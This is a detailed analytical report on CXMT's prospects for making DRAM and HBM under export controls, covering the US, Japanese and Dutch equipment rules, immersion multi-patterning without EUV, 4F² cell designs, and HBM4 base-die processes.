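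Which list a machine is on depends on its overlay, the accuracy with which it lines up a new pattern with one already on the wafer. Machines accurate to 1.5 nanometres or better, including ASML's NXT:2000i and later models, are on the strict list. Those between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres, including ASML's older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, are on the conditional list. The bureau also restricts parts and software that would bring an older machine up to the stricter standard or raise its output by more than 1%.

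Etchers for through-silicon vias are on the strict list if they cut more than 7 micrometres of silicon a minute, keep the variation in hole depth across the wafer to 2% or less, and make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose the speed and uniformity figures because mass production depends on them. A slower or less even machine is not on the strict list. At 7 micrometres a minute, a hole 50 micrometres deep takes about seven minutes. A machine half as fast would take fourteen, so CXMT would need twice as many machines for the same output. A separate entry on the strict list covers the etchers that later expose the buried ends of the vias from the back of the wafer.

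Several other entries on the conditional list affect the DRAM itself. They include etchers that cut holes for DRAM capacitors at least 30 times as deep as they are wide, machines that coat such holes with insulator, inspection machines that find defects of 21 nanometres or less, and instruments that check how well patterns line up. Alignment matters most when a chipmaker builds one layer from several exposures.

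The difference between the lists hardly matters to American companies supplying CXMT. Its plants make advanced DRAM, so Lam Research needs a licence to send them any etcher, whether or not it is on either list.

### Why Japanese and Dutch companies can still sell

Companies in Japan and the Netherlands are largely exempt from the foreign direct product rules because both countries are on the bureau's list of those it trusts to control sensitive equipment themselves. A Japanese company shipping an etcher from Japan to CXMT therefore needs no US licence under these rules, even though a US company would need one for a similar machine.

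The exemption has limits. The same Japanese company would need a US licence to ship a conditional-list tool to CXMT from a factory in Malaysia. American-made machines and parts also stay under US law wherever a company ships them from, which affects ASML because its subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in San Diego.

Japan put immersion lithography and other advanced chipmaking equipment on its own export control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands added the older immersion machines to its list in September 2024. ASML can still sell those older machines to Chinese chipmakers if the Dutch government grants a licence. How much equipment CXMT can buy therefore depends heavily on decisions by the Dutch and Japanese governments.

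The US rules on foreign machines with American content also leave a gap for the older immersion machines. US law applies to most foreign goods only above a certain share of American content. The bureau set that share at zero for these machines when they are going to advanced logic plants, so any American content brings them under US law, but the provision does not mention DRAM plants. It also does not apply if the exporting country controls the machines itself, as the Netherlands now does. A separate zero-content rule covers advanced DRAM plants, but the accompanying licence requirement exempts shipments from Japan and the Netherlands.

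The same split applies to maintenance. American companies need permission to service machines in CXMT's DRAM plants, while Dutch and Japanese companies can generally send their own engineers and parts, subject to their governments' rules. The MATCH Act, a bill pending in Congress, would address both gaps.

### Are bonding machines controlled?

The rule texts resolve most of the disagreement among published accounts about bonding tools. Neither the strict nor the conditional list includes a machine for bonding dies or wafers, so no US rule bars bonders from China as a whole. The HBM-related entries cover etching the vias and exposing their ends, which both come before bonding.

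Nearly any American item sent to CXMT's own plants needs a licence, including a bonder. A bonder sent to a separate building that only stacks dies might need one too, because finished HBM exceeds the density limit and the bureau has described packaging as part of producing a chip.

Most leading bonder makers are not American. Besi is Dutch, Hanmi is South Korean, and several others are Japanese. South Korea lacks the exemption that Japan and the Netherlands have, but the wider foreign direct product rule requires a licence for equipment shipped from South Korea only if it is in one part of the conditional list, and that part includes no bonders. A bonder from a company in Singapore or Taiwan could need a licence if it falls under an older, broader entry for ordinary chipmaking equipment.

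Zakaria was therefore right that the controls leave bonding largely open. CXMT can buy bonding machines from several countries, though it may still struggle to bond twelve dies reliably.

### CXMT's legal status

CXMT does not appear on the Entity List in public records to late November 2026. Reuters reported in June that the Trump administration had held off adding CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials flagged as security risks. The Straits Times' *Trump’s commerce chief Lutnick criticised over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation* reported that, by 12 November, the Commerce Department had added no company to the list since October 2025, the longest such gap in over a decade. Officials reportedly feared worsening relations with China.

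*美 공화당 중진 "中 창신메모리 제재해야"…삼성·SK하이닉스 경쟁사에 칼 겨누나* reported that the Republican senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department that day to list CXMT. When the department resumed adding names later that month, it listed the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and six of its affiliates, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

Listing CXMT would change less than the political argument suggests, because its advanced plants have faced the main equipment restrictions since January 2025 even though the company is unlisted. A listing would extend the licence requirement to the rest of the company, including its design offices and any plant that makes only older memory. It would also make it much harder for suppliers to claim ignorance, since the present rules depend on whether a supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a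 plant makes advanced chips.

Even the strictest form of listing would leave the Japanese and Dutch exemptions in place. It also might not cover CXMT's subsidiaries unless the department named them, because the department has suspended its rule on majority-owned subsidiaries until 10 January 2027, according to Yeni Şafak's *US senator demands 'immediate action' on China AI chip loopholes*.

CXMT is on a different list, the Pentagon's register of companies that it links to the Chinese military. That listing does little to stop American companies from dealing directly with CXMT. CXMT sued in August to be removed. A lawyer argued in *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026) that the case could test whether broad ties to China's industry ministry justify the listing.

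### How far stockpiled machines would go

CXMT had time to stock up because its American suppliers held export licences before the December 2024 package of controls. Companies did not have to comply with the controls on via etchers until 31 December 2024, and the definition that covered G4 took effect a month later.

CXMT is equipping a plant in Shanghai in the second half of 2026 that should have two to three times the capacity of its Hefei base, according to Tom's Hardware. With its other projects, that could take CXMT from 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to more than 600,000. Stockpiled machines alone could hardly equip that much new capacity, so CXMT is probably also relying on new Japanese, Dutch and Chinese machines. The expansion is therefore a poor guide to how many American tools CXMT has in reserve.

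HBM took only about 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, so it needs far fewer machines. An etching chamber that takes seven minutes per wafer could process about 6,000 wafers a month if it never stopped. Handling, repairs and deeper holes add time, but a few chambers should still be enough for 5,000 wafers a month, while 100,000 would need dozens. A small stock of via etchers could therefore support samples and limited production of any HBM generation, although it would restrict how far CXMT could expand.

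How long the machines last depends on upkeep. The controls cover specially designed components as well as whole tools, so CXMT cannot freely replace worn American parts. They also cover software keys. If an American machine needs a new key to keep running, the supplier needs the same permission to provide it as it would to export the machine, even if the original sale was legal. CXMT's stockpiled tools may therefore be less useful than their number suggests, unless it also stocked parts or can get them made in China.

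American engineers left CXMT in early 2025, around the time the January rule took effect. Their departure did not stop CXMT's DRAM business. The company now sells memory made on G5 and says it has validated engineering samples from its next process. The loss may affect HBM more, since CXMT is still trying to raise HBM yields and the people who built a machine often know best how to tune it.

### What CXMT can still obtain

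The table applies to CXMT's advanced DRAM plants. "No" means the supplier would need a US licence that it is unlikely to get. If the maker is Japanese or Dutch, its own government may still refuse to allow the export.

| Tool | Main makers | Can CXMT buy it new? | Can CXMT have it serviced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | No, the Dutch government blocks sales to China | China has none |
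| Immersion DUV, overlay of 1.5 nm or better | ASML | Unlikely, needs a Dutch licence | Yes, if the Dutch government allows it |
| Immersion DUV, overlay above 1.5 nm | ASML, Nikon | Yes, with a Dutch or Japanese licence | Yes, by the maker's own engineers |
| American etchers, including those for vias | Lam Research, Applied Materials | No | No |
| Japanese etchers | Tokyo Electron | Yes, if Japan allows it | Yes, if Japan allows it |
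| American deposition machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research | No | No |
| Japanese and Dutch deposition machines | Tokyo Electron, Kokusai Electric, ASM International | Yes, if the maker's government allows it | Yes, on the same terms |
| American inspection and measurement machines | KLA, Applied Materials | No | No |
| Japanese inspection and measurement machines | Hitachi High-Tech, Lasertec | Yes, if Japan allows it | Yes, if Japan allows it |
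| Bonding machines | Hanmi, Besi, several Japanese companies | Yes | Yes |

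## How far can DRAM be shrunk without EUV lithography?

Micron made two DRAM nodes, 1α and 1β, without any EUV lithography, and it builds its HBM3E and HBM4 from 1β dies. Lacking EUV machines therefore does not by itself stop CXMT from making memory dies good enough for HBM4. Doing without EUV gets harder one node later, at 1γ, where all three foreign makers use it on at least one layer.

### How a DRAM cell is laid out

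A DRAM chip stores its bits as charge in a grid of capacitors, with wordlines running in one direction and bitlines in the other. To read a row, the chip puts a voltage on one wordline, which switches on the transistors connecting that row's capacitors to their bitlines. Each capacitor then shares its charge with its own bitline, and amplifiers at the edge of the grid detect whether the bit was a one or a zero.

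The transistors sit in small slanted islands of silicon called active areas. Two wordlines cross each island, so it holds two transistors, which share the silicon in the middle. The bitline connects to this shared silicon through the bitline contact. At each end of the island, a storage node contact leads up to a capacitor, a tall, narrow cylinder above the rest of the cell.

Chipmakers now sink wordlines into trenches in the silicon instead of running them along its surface. This buried wordline reduces the cell's area from 8F² to 6F², where F is the half-pitch. It also lengthens the path under the gate, so less charge leaks away. Wang and colleagues recount that CXMT based its cell on a buried-wordline design from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron use the same basic architecture, so CXMT can follow their earlier development of it.

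The contacts are among the hardest features to make. A bitline contact has to land on a patch of silicon between two buried wordlines, and if it is a few nanometres off, it can touch a wordline and ruin the cell. The storage node contact has to pass between the bitlines and through several layers to reach the end of the silicon island. A chip has billions of these contacts, and they get smaller and closer together with every process node.

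### What immersion lithography can print

The finest pattern a machine can print in one exposure follows from a more general version of the formula in the US rules:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

A lower value of the factor k1 means the chipmaker is working closer to the machine's optical limit. For evenly spaced lines, k1 cannot fall below 0.25, the value the rules use. Near this minimum, the image loses contrast, and small errors in focus or exposure spoil it. With a more practical k1 of 0.28, an immersion machine reaches 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 40 nanometres. ASML says its best immersion machines print features down to 38 nanometres, according to TrendForce's *Micron Pioneers 1γ DDR5 Samples with Reduced EUV Use* (2025).

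DRAM needs much finer lines than that. Chipmakers get them by multi-patterning, which usually works as follows:

1. Print lines in a temporary material, with a half-pitch of 40 nanometres.
2. Coat them with a thin, even film.
3. Etch the film off all the flat surfaces, so that it remains only on the sides of the lines.
4. Remove the original lines, leaving the thin walls of film.

Each printed line leaves two walls, so the same space now holds twice as many lines and the half-pitch is 20 nanometres. Repeating the process on the walls, which is called quadruple patterning, reduces the half-pitch to 10 nanometres. The thickness of the film sets the width of the final lines, so fine lines depend on deposition and etching as much as on lithography.

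The full pitch is twice the half-pitch, so the limits are pitches of about 80 nanometres for one exposure, 40 for double patterning and 20 for quadruple. Measurements from TechInsights, which Choe (2025), in *Memory Technology Trends & Outlook*, presented at an industry conference, show where real chips fall:

| Process | Pitch of active areas (nm) | Pitch of wordlines (nm) | Pitch of bitlines (nm) | Cell area (µm²) |
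|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT G4 | 29.8 | 41.7 | 47.9 | 0.0020 |
| Micron 1β | 24.0 | 34.0 | 39.0 | 0.00133 |
| SK Hynix 1b | 23.4 | 33.1 | 37.9 | 0.00125 |
| Samsung 1b | 23.5 | 32.6 | 37.6 | 0.00123 |

On G4, only the active areas are too fine for double patterning. On Micron's 1β, the wordlines are also too fine, and the bitlines are at the limit. So moving from G4 to a cell like Micron's means using quadruple patterning on more layers.

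Quadruple patterning could still produce the lines of the next node, 1γ. Semiconductor Engineering's *Micron D1α, The Most Advanced Node Yet On DRAM* expected each generation to shrink dimensions to 90–92% of the previous generation's. At that rate, the pitch of Micron's active areas would be about 22 nanometres at 1γ and 20 at the node after it. The lines alone would then require a change from quadruple patterning about two nodes after 1β.

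### Why contact holes are harder than lines

The film in multi-patterning follows the edges of the printed pattern, so it forms lines and loops. But contacts are isolated holes. To make them, a chipmaker prints one set of lines, prints another set across it at an angle, and etches only where the gaps in both sets overlap. Each set may need its own double or quadruple patterning, and the two sets have to line up with each other.

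DRAM capacitors are arranged in a honeycomb, so chipmakers can pattern the holes for them with two crossed sets of lines. Based on the pitches above, neighbouring capacitors on G4 are about 48 nanometres apart, with a row pitch of 41.5 nanometres, which is just within the limit of double patterning. On Micron's 1β they are about 39 nanometres apart, with a row pitch of 34 nanometres, which requires quadruple patterning in both directions.

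EUV helps less here than its shorter wavelength suggests. With a k1 of 0.28 and the 0.33 aperture of ordinary EUV machines, the formula gives a half-pitch of 11.5 nanometres, or a pitch of 23. But an EUV exposure uses fewer photons, and their random arrival roughens small features. According to an article on the chip-industry site SemiWiki, ASML has advised against printing capacitor holes in a single EUV exposure when their centres are less than 40 nanometres apart. The article recommends crossed quadruple patterning with immersion machines instead. Das, Sah and colleagues (2022) needed two EUV masks to make contact holes at a pitch of 32 nanometres. Chen argues in *Bit Line Contacts in 10nm-class DRAM* that bitline contacts about 10 nanometres wide are also better made from crossed lines than from one EUV exposure.

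EUV helps most with less regular patterns. One such layer combines the landing pads under the capacitors with bitline wiring at the edge of the cell grid, so it contains both dense dots and lines running in two directions. *Application of resolution enhancement techniques at high NA EUV* (2023) ranks this layer and the capacitor holes as the most difficult in DRAM, and notes that the industry was considering replacing three immersion masks for the pads with a single EUV exposure. Samsung first tried EUV in its DRAM on this layer, according to a presentation published by EUV Litho.

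### What the extra steps cost

Using three masks instead of one adds two rounds of coating, exposure and etching, and each round can introduce defects. Zakaria cites estimates that EUV cuts process steps at advanced nodes by 20% to 30% and raises yield by 3% to 5%. An industry source quoted by TrendForce said that replacing one EUV layer with immersion multi-patterning is manageable, but that it becomes much harder beyond three layers.

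Alignment errors also add up. Suppose a chipmaker aligns two masks to the same underlying layer, each with a typical error of 2.4 nanometres, the loosest overlay on the US control lists. If the errors are independent, the two masks will typically be misaligned with each other by 2.4 × √2, or 3.4 nanometres. That is a fifth of the half-pitch of Micron's 1β wordlines. With an overlay of 1.5 nanometres, the misalignment falls to 2.1 nanometres, or about an eighth of the half-pitch. The newer immersion machines that CXMT will struggle to buy therefore matter more as the number of masks per layer grows.

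Quadruple patterning from a single mask avoids this problem, but if the film is slightly too thick or too thin, the gaps between lines alternate between wide and narrow. Contacts that should land in the centre of a gap then end up near its edge.

A chipmaker can keep adding masks for as long as it can accept the extra time and scrap, so none of these drawbacks sets a fixed limit. Chinese researchers have considered using six masks for a single layer to make 5-nanometre logic chips without EUV, according to another article on SemiWiki.

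### How Micron did without EUV until 1γ

Micron introduced its 1α generation of DRAM in 2021 without using EUV, which Samsung had already adopted. The memory cell measured 1,672 square nanometres, the smallest TechInsights had seen up to then, so a maker without EUV could lead on density in at least that generation.

Micron followed with 1β in late 2022. Thy Tran, its vice president for DRAM process integration, said the company had taken a form of multi-patterning from its flash memory business and "extended it aggressively," according to an article reposted by StatNano (2022). Choe's measurements suggest that Micron lost little density as a result. Its 1β cell is 6% to 8% larger than those of its Korean rivals, but its overall chip density is within 3% of theirs.

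EUV did not improve Micron's yield at these nodes either. While preparing 1γ, the company tried replacing some immersion steps on 1α and 1β with EUV. Tom's Hardware's *Micron is the last memory maker to join the EUV party* quotes its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, as saying that yield and quality were the same. EUV had matched an immersion process that Micron already had much practice with, so the comparison does not show how difficult that process was to develop.

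Micron first used EUV at its 1γ node, and shipped the first samples in February 2025. It used EUV on just one layer, according to TrendForce, and the node gives over 30% more bits per wafer than 1β, according to Micron's *1 gamma technology brief*. Samsung had begun using EUV in DRAM in 2020 and SK Hynix in 2021. Both planned to use it on more than five layers at 1c, their equivalent of 1γ. Despite using EUV, Samsung had yield problems with 1c from the start of development.

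Micron's experience is a good guide to what immersion lithography can do, but a less reliable guide to what CXMT can do with it. Micron had decades of experience, the best immersion machines ASML sold, and unrestricted access to American etching and inspection tools. The analyst Jim Handy called Micron's 1β process "a real coup" and said the company had used older equipment "smarter than everybody else" for over a decade, which suggests that others would find its approach hard to copy.

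### Can CXMT follow through 1α and 1β?

CXMT announced on 20 September 2026 that G5 was in mass production. It had reached the half-pitch of 11.95 nanometres by quadruple patterning, according to *Chinese chipmaker CXMT's 5th-generation memory-chip platform enters mass production* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. The timing matched TechInsights' forecast of late 2026, which Li of DIGITIMES reported in early 2025. CXMT's ordinary DRAM has kept to schedule better than its HBM.

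G5 is usually described as "roughly 1α", but it may be closer to 1β. Its active areas have a pitch of 23.9 nanometres, almost the same as on Micron's 1β. Its cells probably measure about 0.0013 square micrometres, which also matches Micron's 1β. Micron's 1α cell was a quarter larger.

However, CXMT has not disclosed the wordline and bitline pitches, which determine how tightly the contacts are packed. TechInsights had not yet analysed a G5 chip when Tom's Hardware asked in November. Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT hits 12nm-class DRAM milestone* also warns that one fine dimension does not amount to parity. But a CXMT vice president called the process "on par with the most advanced mass-produced nodes," according to Reuters' *China's CXMT says new memory-chip platform enters mass production* (2026).

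The vice president's claim does not fit the density figures. G5 stores about 0.36 gigabits per square millimetre, against 0.43 for SK Hynix's 1b and roughly 0.57 for Micron's 1γ, so it is about 63% as dense as 1γ. The bank Macquarie similarly estimates that CXMT gets about 65% as much memory from a wafer as the leading processes do, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026).

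Part of the density gap is unrelated to lithography. According to Choe's measurements of 16-gigabit DDR5 chips, the cells take up about 51% of CXMT's G4 die and 57% of SK Hynix's 1b die. The rest is mostly periphery, the circuits that select cells, amplify their signals and move data on and off the chip. CXMT could shrink those circuits with better design and better transistors, without printing finer cells.

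#### High-κ metal gates

The periphery also limits a chip's speed. A transistor switches faster when the insulating layer under its gate is thinner, but below a certain thickness current leaks through. Chipmakers solve this with high-κ materials, which can be thick enough to stop the leak while acting electrically like a much thinner layer. They also replace the usual silicon gate with a metal one. Zakaria reports that this change helped SK Hynix increase speed by 33% and cut power by 21%, both of which are valuable in HBM.

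DRAM makers cannot simply copy the method for making high-κ metal gates from logic chips, because they build the periphery and the cells on the same wafer, and the cells cannot withstand the heat of the standard process. Other DRAM makers introduced these gates at around the 1z node. In late 2025 CXMT was reportedly having trouble with them, which lowered its yield and slowed its expansion.

CXMT says G5 has high-κ metal gates, so they evidently work well enough for it to sell phone memory. Zakaria had expected this, because the process depends mainly on experience and on deposition tools that China can make. CXMT's chips may still be slower than its rivals'. Its first LPDDR6, the newest type of phone memory, was designed for 12.8 gigabits a second per pin, while rivals using EUV reach 14.4, according to The Korea Herald's *CXMT nears LPDDR6 validation days after record IPO*.

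#### The yield of G4 and G5

CXMT publishes no yields for either process. Its low profit margins in 2024 and 2025 lead Wang and colleagues to suspect that G4's yield is still below the 85% to 90% that is normal for a mature 1z process. Laila Khawaja of the research firm Gavekal Technologies has since made the same estimate, according to The Korea Times. Wang and colleagues also calculate that CXMT's DDR5 costs over 30% more per bit to make than its rivals' DDR5.

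CXMT claims that G5 gives at least 50% more dies per wafer than G4, but this figure includes dies that don't work. If G4's yield is 80%, G5 could produce as many working dies per wafer with a yield of only 53%. The extra patterning also makes each wafer more expensive, as an industry official noted in *中 CXMT, D램 생산성 50%↑…삼성·하이닉스 가격 경쟁 압박* (조, 2026). G5 could therefore be in mass production without yet being cheaper per working die than G4.

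HBM dies are harder to make than ordinary ones on the same process. They are larger, so each is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, a process that yields 80% on G4's 67-square-millimetre DDR5 die should yield about 72% on a 100-square-millimetre HBM die. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT's HBM3 dies actually yield closer to 35%. Most of the loss must therefore come from the vias and the stricter speed and heat requirements, problems that a finer node does not automatically solve.

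CXMT has therefore probably already reached 1α, and a process equivalent to 1β looks achievable with the lithography it has. Making 1β-class HBM dies at a good yield is much harder. CXMT has to add quadruple-patterned layers when its dies are already failing for other reasons, and it has to do so without the American tools and engineers that Micron had.

### Which node each HBM generation has used

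The nodes that foreign makers choose for HBM show how advanced the memory dies have to be. Wang identifies 1y and 1z as the nodes used for HBM3, TrendForce reported that Samsung planned to use 1c for HBM4, and TechInsights' *SK hynix D1c DRAM Node Analysis* describes 1c as the basis for SK Hynix's HBM4E. Most of the other entries come from company statements and trade reports. The HBM4E column lists plans and expectations because no one makes HBM4E in volume yet.

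| Maker | HBM3 | HBM3E | HBM4 | HBM4E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 1y or 1z | 1b | 1b | 1c |
| Samsung | 1y or 1z | 1a | 1c | 1c expected |
| Micron | did not sell it | 1β, without EUV | 1β, without EUV | 1γ expected |
| CXMT | G4, roughly 1z | not disclosed | none yet | none yet |

Micron's row matters most for China because the company has sold two generations of HBM with memory dies made entirely by immersion lithography. Its HBM4 was fast enough to win a share of Nvidia's Rubin orders. No one has sold HBM4E with memory dies made this way.

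SK Hynix kept 1b when it moved from HBM3E to HBM4, while Samsung moved ahead by two nodes. Samsung's experience shows the risk of using an older node than rivals. It built its HBM3E on 1a when SK Hynix and Micron were using 1b and 1β, and spent about two years struggling to pass Nvidia's tests. The node may not have been the main cause, but Samsung then chose its newest process for HBM4 to gain an advantage.

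The table suggests that CXMT's G4 is adequate for HBM3 but weak for HBM3E, and that G5 is adequate for HBM3E. If G5 turns out to be as fine as 1β, it could also be used for HBM4, though the result would probably be slower than the best HBM4. If the 11% gap in phone memory carried over, CXMT's HBM4 would reach about 9.8 gigabits a second per pin, compared with 11 for the leaders. That would still exceed the 8 in JEDEC's standard. The base die also affects this speed.

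### Does HBM4E need 1γ?

Zakaria's doubts about CXMT's DRAM for HBM4E assume both that HBM4E needs 1γ and that 1γ needs EUV. Neither is strictly true.

Since no standard prescribes a node, a company could build HBM4E from 1β dies, but would lose capacity, power efficiency and speed.

Without EUV, a twelve-die stack would hold roughly a quarter less memory. SK Hynix's HBM4E samples hold 48 gigabytes in twelve dies, or 32 gigabits per die. Micron's 1γ node fits 30% more bits into a given area than its 1β, so a 1β die of the same size would hold 32 ÷ 1.3, or about 24.6 gigabits. In practice that means a 24-gigabit die and a 36-gigabyte stack. G5 is less dense, so a 24-gigabit die would also have to be nearly a fifth larger on it. These figures slightly overstate the penalty, because the vias and the interface take up about the same space on any node.

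When dies are larger, fewer fit on each wafer and each is more likely to have a defect, so the cost of a working die rises faster than its area. CXMT already bears this extra cost in ordinary memory. Its 16-gigabit DDR5 die measured 68 square millimetres in an unofficial teardown, compared with 49 for a modern Samsung die, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-made DDR5 memory chips use less advanced chipmaking technology*.

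Power is a more serious problem. Micron's 1γ die uses 20% less power than its 1β die, so a 1β die uses a quarter more for the same work. The maker could limit the heat by running the memory more slowly or stacking fewer dies, but customers want both speed and capacity from HBM4E.

HBM4E differs from HBM4 mainly in speed. Samples run at 14 to 16 gigabits a second per pin, compared with about 11 for the best HBM4. Micron's 15% speed gain from 1β to 1γ would raise 11 to only about 12.7, so even the foreign makers need better circuits and base dies as well as a newer node. CXMT would have to achieve the whole improvement without a newer node. If its chip reached only 11 or 12 gigabits a second, it would be a fast HBM4, even if CXMT sold it as HBM4E.

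Making 1γ DRAM without EUV may be more feasible than Zakaria suggests. Micron uses EUV on only one layer at that node, and three immersion masks might replace it. Quadruple patterning could still print lines that fine. Micron might well have managed this with a lower yield. CXMT would have looser alignment and a less mature process, so it could plausibly make 1γ samples with immersion lithography by the end of the decade, but a profitable 1γ HBM die seems implausible.

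Without EUV, HBM4 is therefore the practical limit for CXMT's memory dies, unless the company can make them denser and faster in some way other than printing finer lines.

### Changing the cell instead of shrinking it

CXMT is trying to shrink its DRAM cells by changing their shape. In the usual 6F² layout, where F is the half-pitch, the transistor lies on its side and takes up part of the cell's area. If the transistor stands upright with the capacitor directly above it, the cell can shrink to two half-pitches by two, or 4F². According to The Korea Times' *CXMT's new DRAM tech to test Korean memory makers' dominance* (2026), this saves a third of the area and fits 50% more cells into the same space without finer printing.

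A 4F² cell layout could be worth more than a node to a company without EUV. At G4's line widths, a perfect 4F² cell would measure 0.00133 square micrometres, the same as Micron's 1β cell. At G5's line widths, it would measure about 0.0009, smaller than the roughly 0.0011 that Micron would reach at 1γ through normal shrinking. Real cells rarely match the ideal layout, but the calculation shows why shares in all three foreign makers fell when CXMT announced its plans in October.

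CXMT's president, Cao Kanyu, said that month that the company's first 4F² product, a memory module for servers, would go on sale by the end of 2026. CXMT calls the design a vertical surrounded gate because the gate wraps around an upright channel, which helps control leakage. The company published papers on the technology in 2021, 2023 and 2025, showed a research chip with a full 8-gigabit array in 2023, and holds more than 300 related patent families, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT president says company's first 4F² DRAM will be a server DDR5* (2026).

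On 31 October CXMT said its sixth-generation process, which uses this cell, had passed validation with engineering samples and could move towards mass production once customers had qualified it. It claimed to be the first company to reach this stage, according to Global Times' *CXMT completes engineering sample validation for sixth-generation DRAM technology platform* (2026). CXMT has not disclosed the process's density, speed, yield or line width. South Korean reports say the first products may use 4F² only in part. The brokerage Nomura expects volume production in 2027 or 2028.

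CXMT's rivals are moving to 4F² more slowly, partly because they can keep shrinking the older 6F² cell with EUV. SK Hynix intends to extend 6F² before switching. Samsung reportedly had a working 4F² die in April and was aiming for mass production in 2028, but later reports cast doubt on that date. Micron has left 4F² off its roadmap. It argues that smaller transistors do not necessarily make memory denser, because the capacitors limit density.

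Micron's objection is serious for CXMT. A capacitor has to hold enough charge for the amplifiers to detect, and how much it can hold depends roughly on the area of its walls. If its footprint shrinks by a third, its diameter falls by 18%, so it has to be 22% deeper to keep the same wall area, which raises its ratio of depth to width by half. G5's capacitors are already 45 times as deep as they are wide, so a 4F² version with the same insulator would need a ratio of about 68. SK Hynix expects ratios above 100 once DRAM dimensions fall below 10 nanometres.

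Such holes are hard to etch because they are more likely to bend, narrow or stop short as they get deeper. The chipmaker then has to line each one with insulator that is equally thick at the top and the bottom. The upright transistors also need gates that fit evenly around billions of thin pillars. A 4F² cell therefore replaces dependence on EUV with heavier dependence on etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers are closer to their foreign rivals than they are in lithography.

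The industry also expects to make 4F² cells and their periphery on separate wafers and then bond the wafers. Processing the two separately would remove the heat conflict that makes high-κ metal gates difficult in DRAM. CXMT has worked on this kind of bonding since 2019. For HBM, though, each memory die would consist of two bonded layers, which the maker would then have to thin, pierce with vias and stack.

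In 3D DRAM, makers would build cells in many layers on one die, as they already do in flash memory. Density would then depend mainly on the number of layers, so fine lithography would matter much less. Etching and deposition would be even harder, because each hole would have to pass through every layer and each layer would need working transistors and capacitors. TrendForce's *CXMT* lists 3D DRAM as part of the company's longer-term path after G5, and SK Hynix plans it for nodes of 10 nanometres and below.

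Neither design is likely to change CXMT's HBM soon. DDR5 made on CXMT's G4 process was on sale by January 2025, and the company delivered HBM3 samples made on the same process about nine months later, but it still does not make HBM3 in volume. If 4F² memory reaches volume production in 2027 or 2028, as Nomura expects, HBM based on it would probably not do so until 2029 or later.

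## Who could make the base die for HBM4 and later?

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could probably make a good enough base die for HBM4, and perhaps for HBM4E, without EUV. In late 2025 Zakaria expected the base die to start holding CXMT back at HBM4, one generation before the memory dies would. Since then, Micron has sold fast HBM4 with a base die made on an ordinary memory process, and TSMC has said its old 12-nanometre-class process is fast enough for HBM4E.

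### What the base die does

To read data, a processor sends a command across the interposer to the base die. A block of circuits called the physical interface, or PHY, receives the command, and the base die passes it up through the vias to the right memory die. The data comes back down the same way, and the PHY sends it to a matching PHY on the processor.

SK Hynix's HBM4 has a footprint of 12.8 by 11 millimetres, more than 20,000 vias and 16,148 tiny solder bumps under the base die, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). On a base die of that size, Samsung's usual PHY takes up more than 8 by 4 millimetres, nearly a quarter of the area, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung reveals three-phase HBM roadmap that puts logic and compute inside memory* (2026).

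Up to HBM3E, manufacturers made the base die on the same kind of process as the memory dies. This kept the work in-house, but transistors made on a DRAM process are slow and need a fairly high voltage. HBM4 doubled the number of data pins, so the base die needed twice as many circuits to send and receive data, and each had to run faster. Samsung says it is hard to send signals through the vias faster, so each generation has added more vias instead. Total power has kept rising because bandwidth has grown faster than energy per bit has fallen.

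A logic process, the kind used for processors, makes these circuits smaller and lets them run at a lower voltage. TSMC gives 1.1 volts for an HBM3E base die made on a DRAM process and 0.8 volts for an HBM4 base die made on its N12 logic process, according to Hardwareluxx's *HBM4E und HBM5* (2026). The energy needed to switch a circuit rises with the square of the voltage, so the lower voltage cuts it to 0.8² ÷ 1.1², or about 53% of the HBM3E level, before counting the benefit of smaller circuits. The saving is especially useful in the base die because its heat has to escape through the whole stack above it.

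### What the foreign makers chose

| Maker | HBM4 base die | HBM4 speed per pin (Gb/s) | HBM4E base die | HBM4E speed per pin (Gb/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | TSMC logic process | above 10 | TSMC expected | up to 16 in samples |
| Samsung | its own 4 nm logic process | 11.7 | its own 4 nm logic process | 14, up to 16 |
| Micron | its own DRAM process | above 11 | TSMC logic process | not announced |

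DIGITIMES Asia's *SK Hynix deepens TSMC ties with HBM4, advances memory-logic integration* (2026) reports SK Hynix's choice of TSMC. Schilling (2026), in *Hot Chips 2026*, gives Samsung's HBM4 speed. Financial News (2026) reports that Samsung kept the same 4-nanometre process for HBM4E, partly to protect its yield. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives Micron's speed and reports its plan to move to TSMC.

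The three companies' HBM4 speeds are close. Samsung uses a far more advanced process for its base die than Micron does, and its memory dies are a node newer, yet its HBM4 is at most about 6% faster. When Micron's parts ran at 9 gigabits a second and its rivals' at 10, Zakaria estimated that making the base die on a memory process reduced bandwidth by about 10%. Micron has since closed part of that gap without changing the type of base die. At HBM4 speeds, a logic process seems to save power more than it adds speed.

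Micron's switch to TSMC for HBM4E suggests that memory processes become inadequate for base dies at higher speeds. But the process that replaces them does not have to be very advanced. TSMC now says that a base die made on its N12 process can reach 16 gigabits a second per pin, the top speed of the HBM4E samples, compared with the 10 gigabits it gives for HBM4 on the same process.

At full speed, an HBM4E stack would use almost 90% more power than an HBM4 stack to move its data. TSMC rates each generation by dividing its bandwidth by the energy it uses per bit, and gives 1.1 for HBM4 and 1.5 for HBM4E. The rating rises by only 36% while bandwidth rises by 60%, so the energy per bit must rise by about 17%.

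TSMC has offered customers this trade-off from the start. In 2024 it described its 12-nanometre base die as cheaper and its 5-nanometre one as using much less power (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC to build base dies for HBM4 memory*, 2024). TSMC plans to use its 3-nanometre-class N3P process for custom versions of HBM4E.

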